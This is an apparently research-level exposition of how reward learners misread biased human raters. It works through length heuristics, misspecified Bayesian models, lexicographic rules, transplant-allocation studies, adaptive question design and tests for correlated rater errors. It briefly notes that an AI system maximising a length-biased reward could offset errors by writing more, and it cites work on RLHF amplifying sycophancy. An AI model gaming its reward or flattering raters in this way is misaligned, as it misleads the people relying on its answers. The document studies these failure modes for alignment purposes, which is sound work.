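The top row assumes only flip noise. In the bottom row the rater always chooses by length, so A and B predict the same choices and have the same likelihood. A fits best at intermediate values of h, because the rater chose the longer answer in 6 of the 8 conflict comparisons. With a flat prior on h, the exact average of A's likelihood is about 0.00236, so the data favour A by about 2.4 to 1. A learner that started with even odds would give A a probability of 70%.

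With the same flip rate and no heuristic, the data favoured B by 130,000 to 1. Adding the heuristic leaves B's likelihood unchanged but raises A's by a factor of about 310,000, because it gives a common cause for six choices that would otherwise be six separate random errors under A.

This works because all six exceptions fall among the conflict comparisons, the only pairs in which the heuristic can produce a wrong choice. If four of them had been on ordinary pairs instead, the rater would have picked answers that were both shorter and less accurate, which neither accuracy nor length explains. Including the heuristic would then have raised A's likelihood by a factor of only 2.4.

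B also has exceptions, the two choices of the shorter answer, which must be flips if B is true. The 12 ordinary pairs don't distinguish A from B directly, but they matter when the flip rate ε is unknown because they suggest that flips are rare. With a flat prior on ε from 0 to one half, the data favour A by 1.4 to 1. Without the 12 pairs, the remaining data would favour B by 1.6 to 1, because a high flip rate could then easily account for the two exceptions.

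| Assumption about the flip rate | Odds with flips alone | Odds with flips and the length heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% | 96 million to 1 for B | 43 to 1 for A |
| Fixed at 5% | 130,000 to 1 for B | 2.4 to 1 for A |
| Flat prior from 0 to one half | 212 to 1 for B | 1.4 to 1 for A |
| Fixed at 30% | 30 to 1 for B | 2.3 to 1 for B |

A's lead is small, and it also depends on the prior for h. Under a flat prior, a rater is as likely to use the shortcut 90% of the time as 10% of the time. The Beta(1, 4) prior, which Abels and colleagues use for the rates of random choices and one-step planning, is more sceptical, with a mean of 20%. With that prior and ε = 0.05, the data favour B by 2.4 to 1, so twenty choices are too few to settle which is right. With 40 choices in the same proportions, A leads under both priors, by about 11 to 1 with the flat one and 1.1 to 1 with the sceptical one.

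The learner also estimates the heuristic rate, h, starting from a flat prior. If A is true, the estimate averages 72%. If B is true, the estimate stays at 50%, because the reward and the heuristic always favour the same answer, so the choices carry no information about h.

### A push added to the log-odds

A rater may instead weigh everything together but give length more credit than it deserves. The heuristic then adds a push to the log-odds of every choice:

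P(1 over 2) = σ(β(r₁ − r₂) + b(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the lengths of the two answers and b is the bonus per unit of length. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model from 2024, BARP, in which each rater's bias depends on the group an item belongs to.

A push and a switch differ most when one option is much better. Suppose the shorter answer has a reward advantage of 1, with β = 1. The rater chooses it 27% of the time under a push of 2 towards the longer answer, and 37% of the time under a switch with h = 50%. If the reward advantage grows to 5, these figures rise to 95% and 50%. A large enough difference in quality overcomes a push, but a rater who has switched to the heuristic ignores quality. A push also shrinks to nothing as the answers approach equal length, while a switch is just as strong for a gap of one word as for a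 gap of 500.

Websites that rank language models by public vote already account for voters' heuristics in the likelihood. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a contest in which AI agents trained chat models and visitors voted on the models' answers. The contest's ratings use a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for differences in length, headers, list items and bold text. The method comes from the ranking site Arena.ai, which has shown ratings adjusted for style by default since May 2025.

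In the contest's second stage, the estimated length coefficient was 0.39 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.56), so an answer whose relative length advantage was one standard deviation greater had about 48% higher odds of winning. In the first stage the estimate was only 0.17, and its interval included zero. The correction narrowed the spread of first-stage ratings from 365 points to 208. Before the correction, a reference model from NVIDIA was 21 points ahead of the best agent-trained model; afterwards, the two were level.

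The estimated bias toward one feature can include the effects of others that the model leaves out. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted such a model to about 137,000 votes on French-language answers. When bold text was the only style feature in the model, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. Adding other formatting features lowered this to 19%, and then adding length and measures of language, on a slightly smaller set of votes, lowered it to 11%. In that last model, one standard deviation more length was associated with 8.3% higher odds.

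Zilinskas and colleagues do not conclude that the 8.3% is bias, because removing the effect of length can also remove information about quality. They compared the adjusted rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjustment made them better measures of capability. The formula gives no way to distinguish bias from a real preference for length, because b multiplies the length gap exactly as a reward weight on length would.

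### Altered features and other decision rules

Some heuristics change the features before the rater compares them. The log-odds of choosing option 1 are then

β × Σᵢ wᵢ[gᵢ(fᵢ(x₁)) − gᵢ(fᵢ(x₂))]

where fᵢ is a feature, wᵢ is its weight and gᵢ is the rater's way of simplifying it. A rater who ignores a feature has gᵢ = 0. A rater who treats the number of dependents as a yes-or-no matter has gᵢ = 1 for any number above zero and gᵢ = 0 otherwise. A logarithm compresses large values, so that an extra year of life counts for less the more years a patient already stands to gain. φ contains whatever the learner does not know about these functions, such as where a threshold lies.

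Suppose two kidney patients differ only in that one has three dependents and the other has one. If each dependent is worth 1 and β = 1, a rater who counts them all chooses the first patient 88% of the time, while a rater who considers only whether a patient has any dependents chooses at random. If the learner's likelihood includes this threshold, the second rater's choice doesn't change its estimate of how much dependents matter.

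Other raters use tallying or a lexicographic rule instead of a weighted sum. A rater who tallies counts the features that favour each option, n₁ and n₂, and chooses option 1 with probability σ(β(n₁ − n₂)). A rater who follows a lexicographic rule goes through the features in order of importance and chooses based on the first one that differs between the options. The best-known version, take-the-best, orders features by how well they predict the right answer.

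The three rules can give different answers for the same pair. Suppose one patient would gain 15 more years of life, while the other has one more dependent and has waited one year longer. A weighted sum may favour the first patient, but tallying favours the second by two features to one. A lexicographic rule picks the first patient if it compares years of life first, and the second if it starts with either of the other features.

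*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) and *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) both turn take-the-best into a likelihood. If λ is the chance of a random guess, the probability of choosing the option that the deciding feature favours is

(1 − λ)σ(β) + λ/2

This is the same for every pair in which some feature differs, because the rule ignores the size of the difference. If no feature differs, the rater guesses. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) adds a just-noticeable difference, so that the rater chooses by a feature only if the gap exceeds a threshold. The unknowns in φ then include the order of the features. Five features have 120 possible orders, few enough for a learner to check them all.

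The learner may also be unsure which rule the rater follows. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) revisits experiments in which people used different rules depending on what they knew. They relied on one attribute when they knew how the attributes ranked in importance but not whether higher or lower values were better, and combined several when they knew neither. A learner can handle this uncertainty by giving each rule a prior probability and treating the choice of rule as part of φ. Researchers have also written other kinds of decision-making into likelihoods, such as short-sighted planning and regret.

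### Two-stage models of kidney-allocation choices

Cousins and colleagues developed a general model of raters who simplify features, and tested it on real choices about who should receive a kidney. In the model, the rater first uses "editing rules" to transform each feature separately, for example by applying a threshold, then combines the edited features and picks an option.

They derive this structure from five axioms about the probability of choosing one option over another:

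- **Complementarity:** the order in which the options appear does not matter.
- **Weak transitivity:** the probability of choosing option 1 over option 3 is a continuous function of two other probabilities, those of choosing 1 over 2 and 2 over 3.
- **Codomain span:** for any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some other option against which the rater would choose it with that probability.
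- **Noninteractive compositionality:** the effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** the same holds except for certain context features, which can alter how the others count.

The first three axioms imply that each option has a score and that the probability of choosing one option over another is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. Adding the fourth axiom makes the score a sum of separately edited features. Replacing the fourth with the fifth lets the editing of one feature depend on another, so years of life might count differently for patients with and without dependents. The weighted-sum Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every editing rule is a straight line and the S-shaped function is logistic.

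The real choices came from two earlier studies in which people compared pairs of hypothetical patients over ten days. In Study One, 15 participants made about 383 usable choices each between patients described by their dependents, the decades of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. In Study Two, 40 participants made about 330 usable choices each between patients described by five features, including years on the waiting list and obesity. Cousins and colleagues also simulated five raters, who each made 1,000 choices using rules like those people had described in interviews. They fitted a separate model to each rater, using 70% of the choices for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this 20 times.

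| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion model, which also uses response times | 89% | 88% | not run |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
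| Bradley–Terry with a neural-network score | 90% | 78% | 77% |

The two-stage model predicts real choices at most one percentage point more accurately than an ordinary weighted sum, and the standard deviations are 5 or 6 points. The gain is clearer for the simulated raters, which were designed to use heuristics. In this setting, a model without the heuristics can predict choices almost as well as one with them, so predictive accuracy alone doesn't reliably show whether a rater uses them.

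The two-stage model also shows the rule a rater seems to follow. In the model fitted to one participant in Study One, the first dependent mattered much more than the second, past crimes hardly mattered, and extra decades of life counted only for patients with no dependents. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression. One simulated rater gave a point for the larger gain in life years, a point for having any dependents and a point for more than six years of waiting, with random noise added to the difference in points. The model's fitted curves showed both thresholds, which were hard to see in the logistic regression or the decision tree.

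The axioms also rule out some real heuristics. Suppose patients A, B and C score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on three features. A rater who tallies prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Giving each patient a single overall score cannot reproduce this cycle. One of the five simulated raters tallied, so the two-stage model could only approximate that rater's rule.

Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes violate the axioms, and that a model which excludes these violations may describe an idealised version of the rater. Their method does not try to separate values from shortcuts, so anyone using it to learn rewards would still have to decide whether a fitted threshold belongs in w or in φ.

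### Treating the rule as the preference

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, put the whole rule on the side of the values. Their method, LORI, assumes that a decision-maker has several reward functions in order of priority, and that a lower one matters only when the higher ones show no significant difference. If Δᵢ is option 1's advantage on reward i and tᵢ is the smallest difference that counts, then the probability that option 1 is clearly better on that reward is

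Bᵢ = σ(βᵢ(Δᵢ − tᵢ))

The probability that option 2 is clearly better has the same form with −Δᵢ in place of Δᵢ, and the remaining probability, Nᵢ, is that neither is. The probability of choosing option 1 is then

P(1 over 2) = B₁ + N₁B₂ + N₁N₂B₃ + …

LORI learns the reward functions, their order and the thresholds from the choices.

A single reward function cannot always represent such priorities. If every feature is yes-or-no, a weighted sum with weights such as 4, 2 and 1 gives the same choices as a lexicographic rule. With two or more continuous features, no single reward function can reproduce a strict lexicographic order. If the rule also has thresholds and the rater makes random errors, the choices can form a cycle in which A is more likely than not to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.

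Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment, where the first priority was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above a threshold and the second was to shrink the tumour. LORI predicted 92.4% of new choices, compared with 89.1% for a method that learns a single reward. The simulated choices came from LORI's own model, so the test favoured LORI.

They then applied LORI to US liver transplants from 2019, using about 2.45 million comparisons implied by which patient received each organ. They described each possible match by need, meaning how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit, meaning how many extra days the organ would give. A single reward function traded the two off at a constant rate, so a large enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need. With LORI, they found instead that need came first, and that almost no benefit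 could outweigh a difference in need of more than about 65 days.

This matches US practice, which offers livers to patients according to how sick they are and lets doctors decline an offer to wait for a better match. The order reflects a deliberate policy, so it makes sense here to read it as a preference. But a hurried rater who stops at the first feature that differs could produce choices of the same form. In that case, a learner that followed the recipe would put the stopping rule in φ and average over it, whereas LORI would treat it as part of what the rater wants.

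## When ignoring the heuristic makes the learner certain of the wrong reward

A learner that allows only for random flips cannot represent a rater who often chooses by length. Its model is misspecified, which means that no combination of reward parameters and flip rate reproduces the process behind the choices. Even though no combination fits well, the learner's posterior keeps narrowing as choices accumulate, and it can narrow around the wrong reward.

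Most reward learners are in this position. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods fix the rationality parameter β, and so in effect treat every departure from the reward as uniform noise rather than systematic bias.

### Why a wrong model still becomes certain

Bayes' rule compares the candidate rewards only with one another, so a candidate can become the most probable without fitting the rater's choices well. If each choice is typically 10% more probable under one candidate than under another, the odds between them reach about 14,000 to 1 after 100 choices, even if both predict the choices badly.

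The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a candidate predicts. For a single pair, let p be the real probability that the rater picks option 1, and q the probability that the candidate gives to that choice. Then

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. It is the average log-probability per choice that the candidate loses compared with a model that knows p. Let D(w) be the average of this loss over the kinds of pairs in the data. After n choices, the odds in favour of w₂ over w₁ have grown by a factor of roughly

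exp(n × [D(w₁) − D(w₂)])

The posterior therefore concentrates on the value with the smallest D, called the pseudo-true value. If the model is correct, this is the true value and its D is zero. The posterior still concentrates there if the model is wrong, even though the smallest D may then be well above zero.

If the observed proportions in the 20-pair example are the real probabilities, the rater picks the longer answer in 75% of conflict comparisons. When the learner assumes a 5% flip rate, this probability is 5% under hypothesis A (accuracy determines the reward) and 95% under hypothesis B (length outweighs accuracy). The divergences on these pairs are 1.70 for A and 0.23 for B, and on the other pairs both are 0.05. Averaged over all 20 pairs, D is 0.71 for A and 0.12 for B. Both hypotheses are wrong about the rater, but because of the difference of 0.59, each choice multiplies the odds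 in favour of B by 1.8 on average. Over 20 choices, this gives the odds of 130,000 to 1 found earlier.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a wrong model ends up confined to a particular set of values. That set can contain more than one value, and the posterior need not converge within it. This would happen if the rater picked the longer answer in exactly half of all conflict comparisons in the long run, because D would then be the same for A and B. But after 400 conflict comparisons, chance alone would typically put one hypothesis about 20 choices ahead, which at a 5% flip rate gives odds of more than 10^25 to 1. Later choices could reverse the lead, so the learner would swing between near-certainty of A and near-certainty of B.

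Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that, for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters and a single best value, the posterior approaches a normal distribution that concentrates around the pseudo-true value. Whether or not the model is right, the posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many choices make it ten times narrower. The width can also be wrong. In their example, a learner estimates an average from measurements and assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the learner's 95% intervals contain the real average only about 49% of the time.

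A more flexible reward function does not avoid the problem. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed that posteriors in models with infinitely many parameters also concentrate where the KL divergence is smallest.

### A test with Bradley–Terry training

Developers usually train a single best-fitting reward function rather than compute a posterior, but that function converges to the same reward as the posterior would. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average KL divergence between the real choice probabilities and the model's. Training therefore finds the probabilities closest to the real ones, by this measure, that a Bradley–Terry model can produce.

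A test of this used simulated comparisons among 16 items. One dataset came from a Bradley–Terry rater. In the other, choices within sets of three items were made slightly circular, so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A a little more often than before. No reward function can reproduce such a circle. But each item's extra wins equal its extra losses, so the best-fitting reward function stays the same.

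| | 128 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward, Bradley–Terry data | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Error in the reward, circular data | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Error in choice probabilities, Bradley–Terry data | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Error in choice probabilities, circular data | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The learned reward approached the predicted target on both datasets, while the predicted choice probabilities remained much less accurate on the circular data. This confirms which reward training converges to, but it is weak evidence about how much harm a wrong model does, because Pukdee and colleagues chose distortions that don't change the best-fitting reward. A preference for length does change it, because the longer answer gains on every pair. The fitted reward can even be lower on average for the group of answers that raters tend to favour, as in a four-answer case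 constructed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

The theorem also implies that the pseudo-true value depends on which pairs the dataset contains, because D is an average over those pairs. Two learners with the same wrong model and the same rater can therefore converge to different rewards if they ask the rater to compare different pairs.

### The more-than-half criterion

If the rater follows the reward exactly apart from flips, the flip-noise learner's choice between a true value and a wrong one comes down to a count. Suppose that the learner assumes a flip rate ε below one half. Where the true value and the wrong one predict the same choice, their probabilities are equal and cancel. That leaves the m pairs on which they disagree, where every choice contradicts exactly one of them. If s of these choices side with the wrong value, the odds in its favour are

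(1 − ε)^s ε^(m−s) / [ε^s (1 − ε)^(m−s)] = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(2s−m)

For any assumed flip rate ε below one half, (1 − ε)/ε is greater than one, so the wrong value wins exactly when s is more than half of m. The same is therefore true for a learner that averages over these flip rates.

Random flips can meet this criterion by chance, but the probability of this approaches zero as the number of choices grows. With a real flip rate of 30%, the chance that more than half of 8 choices favour the wrong value is about 6%. With 80 choices, it is about 1 in 18,000.

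A heuristic can meet the criterion permanently. Suppose the heuristic and the wrong value favour the same options wherever the wrong value and the truth disagree. The rater's choices on those pairs then side with the wrong value at the heuristic rate, h, so the learner settles on the wrong value in the long run whenever h exceeds one half. If the rater also flips choices at random, at a rate below one half, the threshold stays the same.

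The learner can become certain of the wrong reward even when most of the rater's choices are correct. In the 20-pair example, 14 choices are correct. If only 5% of pairs were conflict comparisons and the rater used the heuristic 60% of the time, 97% of choices would be correct, and the learner would still become certain of the wrong reward. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case, in which someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly.

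A heuristic rate below one half is not always safe either, because the true value has to fit the data better than every rival hypothesis. Suppose that a rater goes by length mainly when the difference in length is large. Of 80 conflict comparisons in a set of 200 pairs, 20 have a large difference, and the rater picks the longer answer in 15 of them. In the other 60, the rater also picks it 15 times. The rater picks the longer answer in only 30 of the 80, so A fits far better than B. But a third hypothesis, C, gives length a small weight, just enough to decide the 20 pairs with a large difference. A and C disagree only on those 20, and the rater's choice matches C in 15 of them. With a flat prior on the flip rate, the data favour C over A by about 250 million to 1.

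### From 20 choices to 200

More data in the same proportions makes the flip-noise learner's mistake far worse. With 200 choices, the running example has 120 ordinary pairs and 80 conflict comparisons. The rater picks the more accurate answer in every ordinary pair and the longer answer in 60 of the conflict comparisons. A now contradicts 60 choices and B contradicts 20.

With a flat prior on ε from 0 to 1, the likelihood of a hypothesis that contradicts k of n choices is 1/[(n + 1) · C(n, k)], as derived earlier. The odds in favour of B are therefore

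C(200, 60) / C(200, 20) ≈ (7.04 × 10^51) / (1.61 × 10^27) ≈ 4.4 × 10^24

Restricting ε to values below one half makes no visible difference. The learner also estimates a flip rate of about 10%, give or take 2 percentage points, which implies that the rater is reliable.

Now add the heuristic, with ε fixed at 0.05 and a flat prior on h. The likelihoods are

P(choices | A) = 0.95¹²⁰ × ∫₀¹ (0.05 + 0.9h)⁶⁰ (0.95 − 0.9h)²⁰ dh

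P(choices | B) = 0.95¹⁸⁰ × 0.05²⁰

The factor 0.95¹²⁰ appears in both and cancels. To solve the integral, let u = 0.05 + 0.9h, the chance that the record shows the longer answer in a conflict comparison. The integral becomes

(1/0.9) ∫ u⁶⁰ (1 − u)²⁰ du, for u from 0.05 to 0.95

Almost all of the area under this curve lies within these limits, so we can integrate from 0 to 1 instead. The integral is then a beta function, B(61, 21) = 1/[81 × C(80, 20)] ≈ 3.49 × 10^−21, and dividing by 0.9 gives 3.88 × 10^−21. For B, the remaining factor is 0.95⁶⁰ × 0.05²⁰ ≈ 4.39 × 10^−28. The data therefore favour A by about 8.8 million to 1. If A is true, the learner estimates the heuristic rate at 77%, give or take 5 percentage points.

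| Learner's model | Odds after 20 choices | Odds after 200 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Flips only, fixed at 5% | 130,000 to 1 for B | 1.4 × 10^51 to 1 for B |
| Flips only, fixed at 30% | 30 to 1 for B | 5 × 10^14 to 1 for B |
| Flips only, flat prior from 0 to 1 | 204 to 1 for B | 4.4 × 10^24 to 1 for B |
| Flips at 5% and heuristic, sceptical prior on h | 2.4 to 1 for B | 490,000 to 1 for A |
| Flips at 5% and heuristic, flat prior on h | 2.4 to 1 for A | 8.8 million to 1 for A |
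| Flips with flat prior from 0 to one half, and heuristic with flat prior on h | 1.4 to 1 for A | 9.5 million to 1 for A |

With 20 choices, the priors on the heuristic rate and the flip rate considerably affected the result. With 200, every model in the table favours A if it includes the heuristic and B if it doesn't. False certainty in B also grows faster than correct certainty in A. In the long run, 20 more choices multiply the odds in favour of B by about 300 for the learner that averages over flip rates, but multiply the odds in favour of A by only about 6 for the learner that includes the heuristic at a 5% flip rate.

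Steinhardt and Evans found the same pattern in a simulation with a sequence of decisions instead of pairwise choices. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and keeps putting it off. One learner assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise, whose level it infers from the data. After six days of procrastination, it is very confident that Alice does not care about the task. A second learner, which also allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident of this. The first learner corrects its mistake only when Alice does the task on the last day. Because its noise level is not fixed, it can then infer that the whole sequence was very noisy and return almost to its prior.

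### Why a Bradley–Terry learner has no safe threshold

Under the more-than-half criterion, a rater who uses a shortcut 10% of the time does no lasting harm if B is the only rival. Even occasional shortcuts can mislead a Bradley–Terry learner, because it infers how strong a preference is from how often the rater makes that choice.

The clearest case is the additive push described earlier, b per unit of length. If two answers differ by a in accuracy and ℓ in length, the rater's reward has weights w_a and w_ℓ on these differences, and β is 1, then the probability of choosing the first answer is

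σ(w_a·a + w_ℓ·ℓ + b·ℓ) = σ(w_a·a + (w_ℓ + b)·ℓ)

The right-hand side is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with a weight of w_ℓ + b on length, so the learner attributes all of b to the reward, however small b is. The KL divergence at this weight is zero, which means the model matches the choice probabilities exactly and no test of its fit can reveal a problem.

Suppose the rater gives length no value, so w_ℓ = 0, and the push is 0.2. If typical length differences are about one unit and unrelated to accuracy, the learner's 95% interval for the length weight is roughly 0.2 ± 0.4 after 100 choices, which still includes the true value of 0, but narrows to about 0.2 ± 0.04 after 10,000 choices and excludes it.

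A switch has a similar effect. Suppose that the answers in every pair differ by one unit in accuracy and one in length, that the rater's true weights are 2 and 0, and that the rater picks the longer answer regardless of accuracy 10% of the time. The more accurate answer then wins 89.3% of the time if it is longer and 79.3% if it is shorter. To match both figures, the Bradley–Terry weights w_a and w_ℓ have to satisfy

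w_a + w_ℓ = ln(0.893/0.107) ≈ 2.12

w_a − w_ℓ = ln(0.793/0.207) ≈ 1.34

which gives w_a ≈ 1.73 and w_ℓ ≈ 0.39. The more accurate answer wins most comparisons of both kinds, yet the learned reward treats about four and a half units of length as worth one unit of accuracy. An AI system that maximises this reward could make up for an error by writing more.

### When ignoring the structure does no harm

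Some wrong models of the rater still lead to the right weights, apart from their scale. Suppose that the rater's choices depend only on the reward gap, through some unknown increasing function Φ:

P(1 over 2) = Φ(r₁ − r₂)

Statisticians call Φ the link function and the whole model a single-index model, because the probability depends on only one number, the reward gap. In the Bradley–Terry model, Φ is logistic. Labels flipped at a constant rate also fit this form, as do errors that are more common on close pairs.

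Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved that a learner can assume the wrong link function and still recover the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another. For pairwise choices, their main conditions are:

- The choice probability depends on the features only through a weighted sum of the feature gaps.
- The loss that the learner minimises is convex (bowl-shaped) in the estimated reward gap, and its average has a proper minimum. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex.
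- Among pairs with the same reward gap, the average gap in each feature is a linear function of that reward gap. This holds if the feature gaps follow a normal distribution or another elliptically symmetric one, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses.

Suppose a rater's true weights on two features are 2 and 1, the feature gaps are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and 20% of choices flip at random. A Bradley–Terry learner that ignores the flips learns weights of about 0.8 and 0.4. These weights understate the rater's decisiveness but still rank every pair of options correctly.

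The symmetry condition can easily fail. Suppose that the options in every pair differ by one unit in only one of two features, that the true weights are 3 and 1, and that 10% of choices flip. A learner that ignores the flips underestimates the larger weight proportionally more than the smaller one. It estimates weights of 1.83 and 0.78, a ratio of 2.4 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, so it would wrongly reject an option that is one unit better on the first feature and 2.7 units worse on the second. A learner that models the flips avoids this error. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) confirms for the simplest kind of regression that the estimated direction may be wrong when the condition fails, and it bounds the error.

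The theorem's guarantee does not hold under a length heuristic, even with perfectly symmetric features. An additive push keeps the single-index form but changes the weighted sum inside it, so the learner recovers the direction of the reward plus the push. If the true weights on accuracy and length are 1 and 0 and the push adds 0.5 to the length weight, the estimated direction is off by 27 degrees. With a switch, the choice probability depends on both the reward gap and which answer is longer, so the theorem's first condition fails.

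The same limit applies to methods that learn the link function from the data. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) presents a way to train language models without assuming a particular link function, because a wrong one can distort the learned reward. The method still assumes that choices depend only on the reward gap. It can therefore correct for an unusual pattern of random errors, but it would count a rater's bias towards longer answers as part of the reward.

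### When the learner chooses its own questions

A learner can save the rater's time by choosing each question based on earlier answers. In Bayesian adaptive design, it estimates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty and asks the one it expects to reduce it most. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that such a learner relies on its model both to choose the data and to interpret them.

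In the running example with a fixed flip rate, the conflict comparisons are the most informative questions because only they distinguish A from B. They are also the only questions on which the heuristic misleads the rater. If all 20 questions were conflict comparisons and the rater picked the longer answer in 15, a learner that assumes 5% flips would favour B by about 6 × 10^12 to 1, compared with 130,000 to 1 for the original mix of questions.

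Here, the choice of questions only speeds up the mistake. In other cases, it can lead the learner to a worse answer than random questions would. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* with a straight line fitted to a curve. A line fitted to data from the whole range is a fair compromise, but one fitted to data from one end can be far off elsewhere. A learner that fitted the right kind of curve could safely extrapolate from one end.

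They then simulated people choosing between a gamble and a certain payoff of zero. Each gamble offered a gain G with probability p and otherwise a loss of size L. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which the value of the gamble is

V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α

and tried to infer α. The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. They gave losses up to twice as much weight and distorted the probabilities, replacing p with exp(−(−ln p)^γ). With γ = 0.5, for example, a 1% chance counts as 12%. No value of α can reproduce such choices.

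In each of 1,000 simulations, the learner asked 100 questions and was tested on how well it predicted choices on all 200 available gambles. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, adaptive questions led to the best possible predictions faster than random ones did. When they followed prospect theory, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones, and the loss of accuracy was generally greater the further their behaviour was from anything the learner could represent.

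Adaptive questions can help even when the learner's model is wrong. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people who made pairwise moral choices by rules that the learner could not represent exactly. Adaptive questions could still beat random ones when the mismatch was small, but they did worse relative to random ones as the mismatch grew.

Sloman and colleagues reduced the harm from adaptive questions in the gambling task by making the learner assume more noise. They lowered its rationality parameter from 1 to 0.1 while keeping the simulated people's at 1. In a simpler task of fitting lines to curves, assuming much more noise removed the harm. To find out why, they gave the learner that assumed more noise the questions that the original learner had chosen. The improvement was almost the same, so it came mainly from drawing weaker conclusions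 from the answers rather than from asking better questions.

With this caution, the learner also gets less information from each answer when its model is right. The caution may not correct the direction of the error, either. In the running example, a learner that assumes 30% of answers are flipped still favours B. Sloman and colleagues fixed the noise level in advance and left learners that average over noise levels to future work.

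A learner's questions and beliefs can also keep changing each other. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies agents whose actions determine what they observe, and notes that these actions sometimes never settle.

Newer methods try to choose questions that are safer under a wrong model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice as a worst-case problem, planning for data that may not follow the model. Tang and colleagues instead split the learner's average squared prediction error into three parts. If f is the truth, g the best prediction the model can make and ĝ the learner's current prediction, then

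(ĝ − f)² = (g − f)² + (ĝ − g)² + 2(g − f)(ĝ − g)

The last part can be negative. If the truth is 0.5 and the model's best prediction is 0.6, a learner that predicts 0.5 cancels the model's error, while one that predicts 0.7 adds to it. Their method favours questions that are informative, resemble the cases the learner will face later and are likely to push its errors in opposite directions. In their experiments, it outperformed methods that aimed for informative questions, representative questions or both. But the learner knows neither f nor g, so it has to guess which way its model is wrong. No choice of questions changes the first part of the error, (g − f)².

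## Testing whether the errors in a dataset are random

A learner that assumes flip noise can become confident whether or not the assumption is right, so its confidence doesn't test the assumption. The raters' choices do, because they can contradict each of three predictions. If errors are random flips, different raters' errors should be unrelated, a single reward function should account for all the choice probabilities, and errors should be equally common on every kind of pair.

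### Whether raters make the same mistakes

Suppose two raters judge the same pairs, with error rates e₁ and e₂. They disagree whenever exactly one of them errs. If their errors are independent, this happens at the rate

e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

Raters who disagree less often than this tend to err on the same pairs.

Suppose a second rater in the 20-pair example behaves like the first. Both always pick the more accurate answer in the 12 ordinary pairs and pick the longer answer 75% of the time in the 8 conflict comparisons. Each errs on 30% of all pairs, so independent errors would make them disagree on 42%. But they can disagree only on the conflict comparisons, and they disagree on 37.5% of those, which is 15% of all pairs.

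Difficulty alone can cause part of such a shortfall. If the 8 pairs were so hard that both raters guessed, each would err on 20% of all pairs. The formula would then predict 32% disagreement, but the raters would actually disagree on 20%, a shortfall of 12 points compared with 27 for the heuristic. Difficulty can raise the error rate on a pair only to one half, the rate expected from guessing, so a higher rate must have a systematic cause.

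Okabe and colleagues ran this test on ten researchers who compared 200 pairs of materials. The researchers looked at diagrams of the energies that electrons in each material can have, and chose the material with the flatter band. A band is a curve on the diagram, and it is flat if the energy hardly changes along it. Flat bands can be a sign of unusual magnetism or superconductivity. A numerical score also ranked the materials by the width of the flattest band that stays close to a reference energy over at least half of the diagram. On the 193 pairs where the score and the majority of researchers each gave a choice, they agreed 83% of the time.

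The test counts each vote against the score as an error. Of the 45 possible pairs of experts, 44 disagreed with each other less often than expected if their errors were independent. This is weaker evidence against independence than it looks, because the count also reached 44 in 4–9% of the team's simulations of experts who voted independently but found some comparisons harder than others.

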